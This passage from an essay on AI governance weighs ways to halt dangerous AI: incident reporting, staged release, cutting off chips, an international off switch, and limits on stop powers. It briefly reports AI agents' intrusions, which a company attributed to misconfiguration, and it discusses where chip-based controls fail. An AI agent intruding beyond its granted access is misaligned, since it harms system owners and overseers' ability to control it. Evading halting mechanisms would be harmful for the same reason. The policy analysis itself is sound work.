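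But a company can easily change a promise it makes to itself. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's record on AI policy, complained that its revised safety policy had dropped a commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange, in which Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility defeats the purpose of a trigger, though it has some value when the science is changing quickly.

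Officials could learn from incident reports when a trigger has been reached. The main objection is that companies will hide problems if a report can cost them weeks of revenue. They can do this without lying, as Cruise's silence about the dragging showed. They can also look less closely for problems or understate how serious an incident was. Calvin also criticised a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its agents' intrusions were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not a sign of misaligned goals. The company later walked the letter back, and Amodei accepted that it could have handled the matter better.

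Regulators could weaken the incentive to hide problems by treating companies that report them promptly more leniently than those that conceal them. Embedded evaluators would help too, because they could report incidents that managers preferred not to disclose. But regulators would still need to be able to halt a dangerous system even when the company had reported the problem promptly, so some incentive to hide problems would remain.

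### Releasing in stages

A developer can offer a new model to a small group first, watch how they use it and then admit more people. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, and Amodei counts an earlier delay to Mythos among the company's costly safety decisions. If something goes wrong early, a halt affects few users, the developer knows who they are, and nobody has had time to become dependent on the model.

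The developer of an open model could first offer access through its own servers and publish the weights months later. This seems to be one of the less burdensome safeguards available, because it only delays publication.

Under staged release, small companies and foreign hospitals outside the chosen group would get new security tools last, and a government that helped choose the group could favour its friends. Staged release also doesn't restrict a developer's own use of its model. Competition makes the practice hard to sustain, because a company that waits three months may lose its customers to a rival with an equivalent model.

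### Cutting off the chips

An authority that cannot find or trust an operator could instead cut off the operator's computing power. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) identifies advanced chips as the main point of control. According to the paper, stopping AI in data centres is fairly simple, but stopping AI spread across personal computers is much harder. Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres and that very few factories make the best chips.

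The method works better against training than against use. A government can look for a site with tens of thousands of chips, but a copy of a finished model needs so few that it could run almost anywhere. Training is also becoming easier to hide, because better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If training a dangerous model takes 50,000 chips today, it would take about 1,900 after three years at the slow rate, or about 14 after two years at the fast rate.

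The United States tightened its chip controls on 19 November 2026. The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS, 2026) wants to stop companies from renting abroad the chips they cannot import.

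Under this rule, data centres already serving such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, and those that don't risk restrictions on future exports rather than a shutdown. The threshold equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far more than anyone needs to run a copy of a model. The rule also formally abolished an export classification for model weights, which the government had said in 2025 it would not enforce.

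Even so, a government could write a faster version for emergencies. The government would need to know which data centre was running the dangerous model, and to switch off only the machines of the customer using it, since other customers there might include hospitals. Such an order would reach a stolen copy on rented servers, which an order to the developer could not.

### An international off switch

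If one country halts a model, people elsewhere may keep using it or build its successor. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), also from MIRI, proposes an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI development worldwide. Governments would build it before deciding whether to use it. MIRI favours an eventual global halt, but argues that even people who oppose one should want the ability to impose one.

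In Barnett's description of such a system, states would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, move large groups of chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that could make the limit useless, and inspect one another to check compliance. People could keep using existing models unless they were catastrophically dangerous.

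The plan is designed to take effect before a dangerous model exists. Once a state has trained one, it could not easily prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. As a last resort, states could power down their chips and let foreign inspectors confirm it, but they would lose the useful work those chips do.

States may refuse to admit inspectors to military data centres, and a state that expects a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. Limits on research would require governments to monitor scientists, perhaps through regular interviews about their work. People who think catastrophe unlikely will find this excessive. Barnett replies that governments can preserve the option of a halt at a relatively small cost today. That claim is more plausible for counting chips than for supervising researchers.

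### Abuse of a stop power

A government that can stop any model within hours can also use that power against a company it dislikes. The Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic, which one judge considered probably retaliatory, suggests this risk is real. Powerful states could also abuse an international system by using inspections to spy on rivals or limits on chips to keep poorer countries behind.

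But rules against abuse of the power to halt a model can make a halt nearly impossible. Calvin objected that a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress seemed to set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a model, and to override parts of state law. Anthropic has an interest in a high bar because it could face such orders, though after June it also had good reason to fear a low one.

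Time limits could partly solve this problem. Officials could order a halt of a few days on limited evidence, provided they gave written reasons and the order lapsed unless a judge extended it on stronger evidence. A government could still abuse this power, but only briefly. The company would have to show officials and the judge the confidential evidence within those few days, including the kind of material that Anthropic removed from METR's report.
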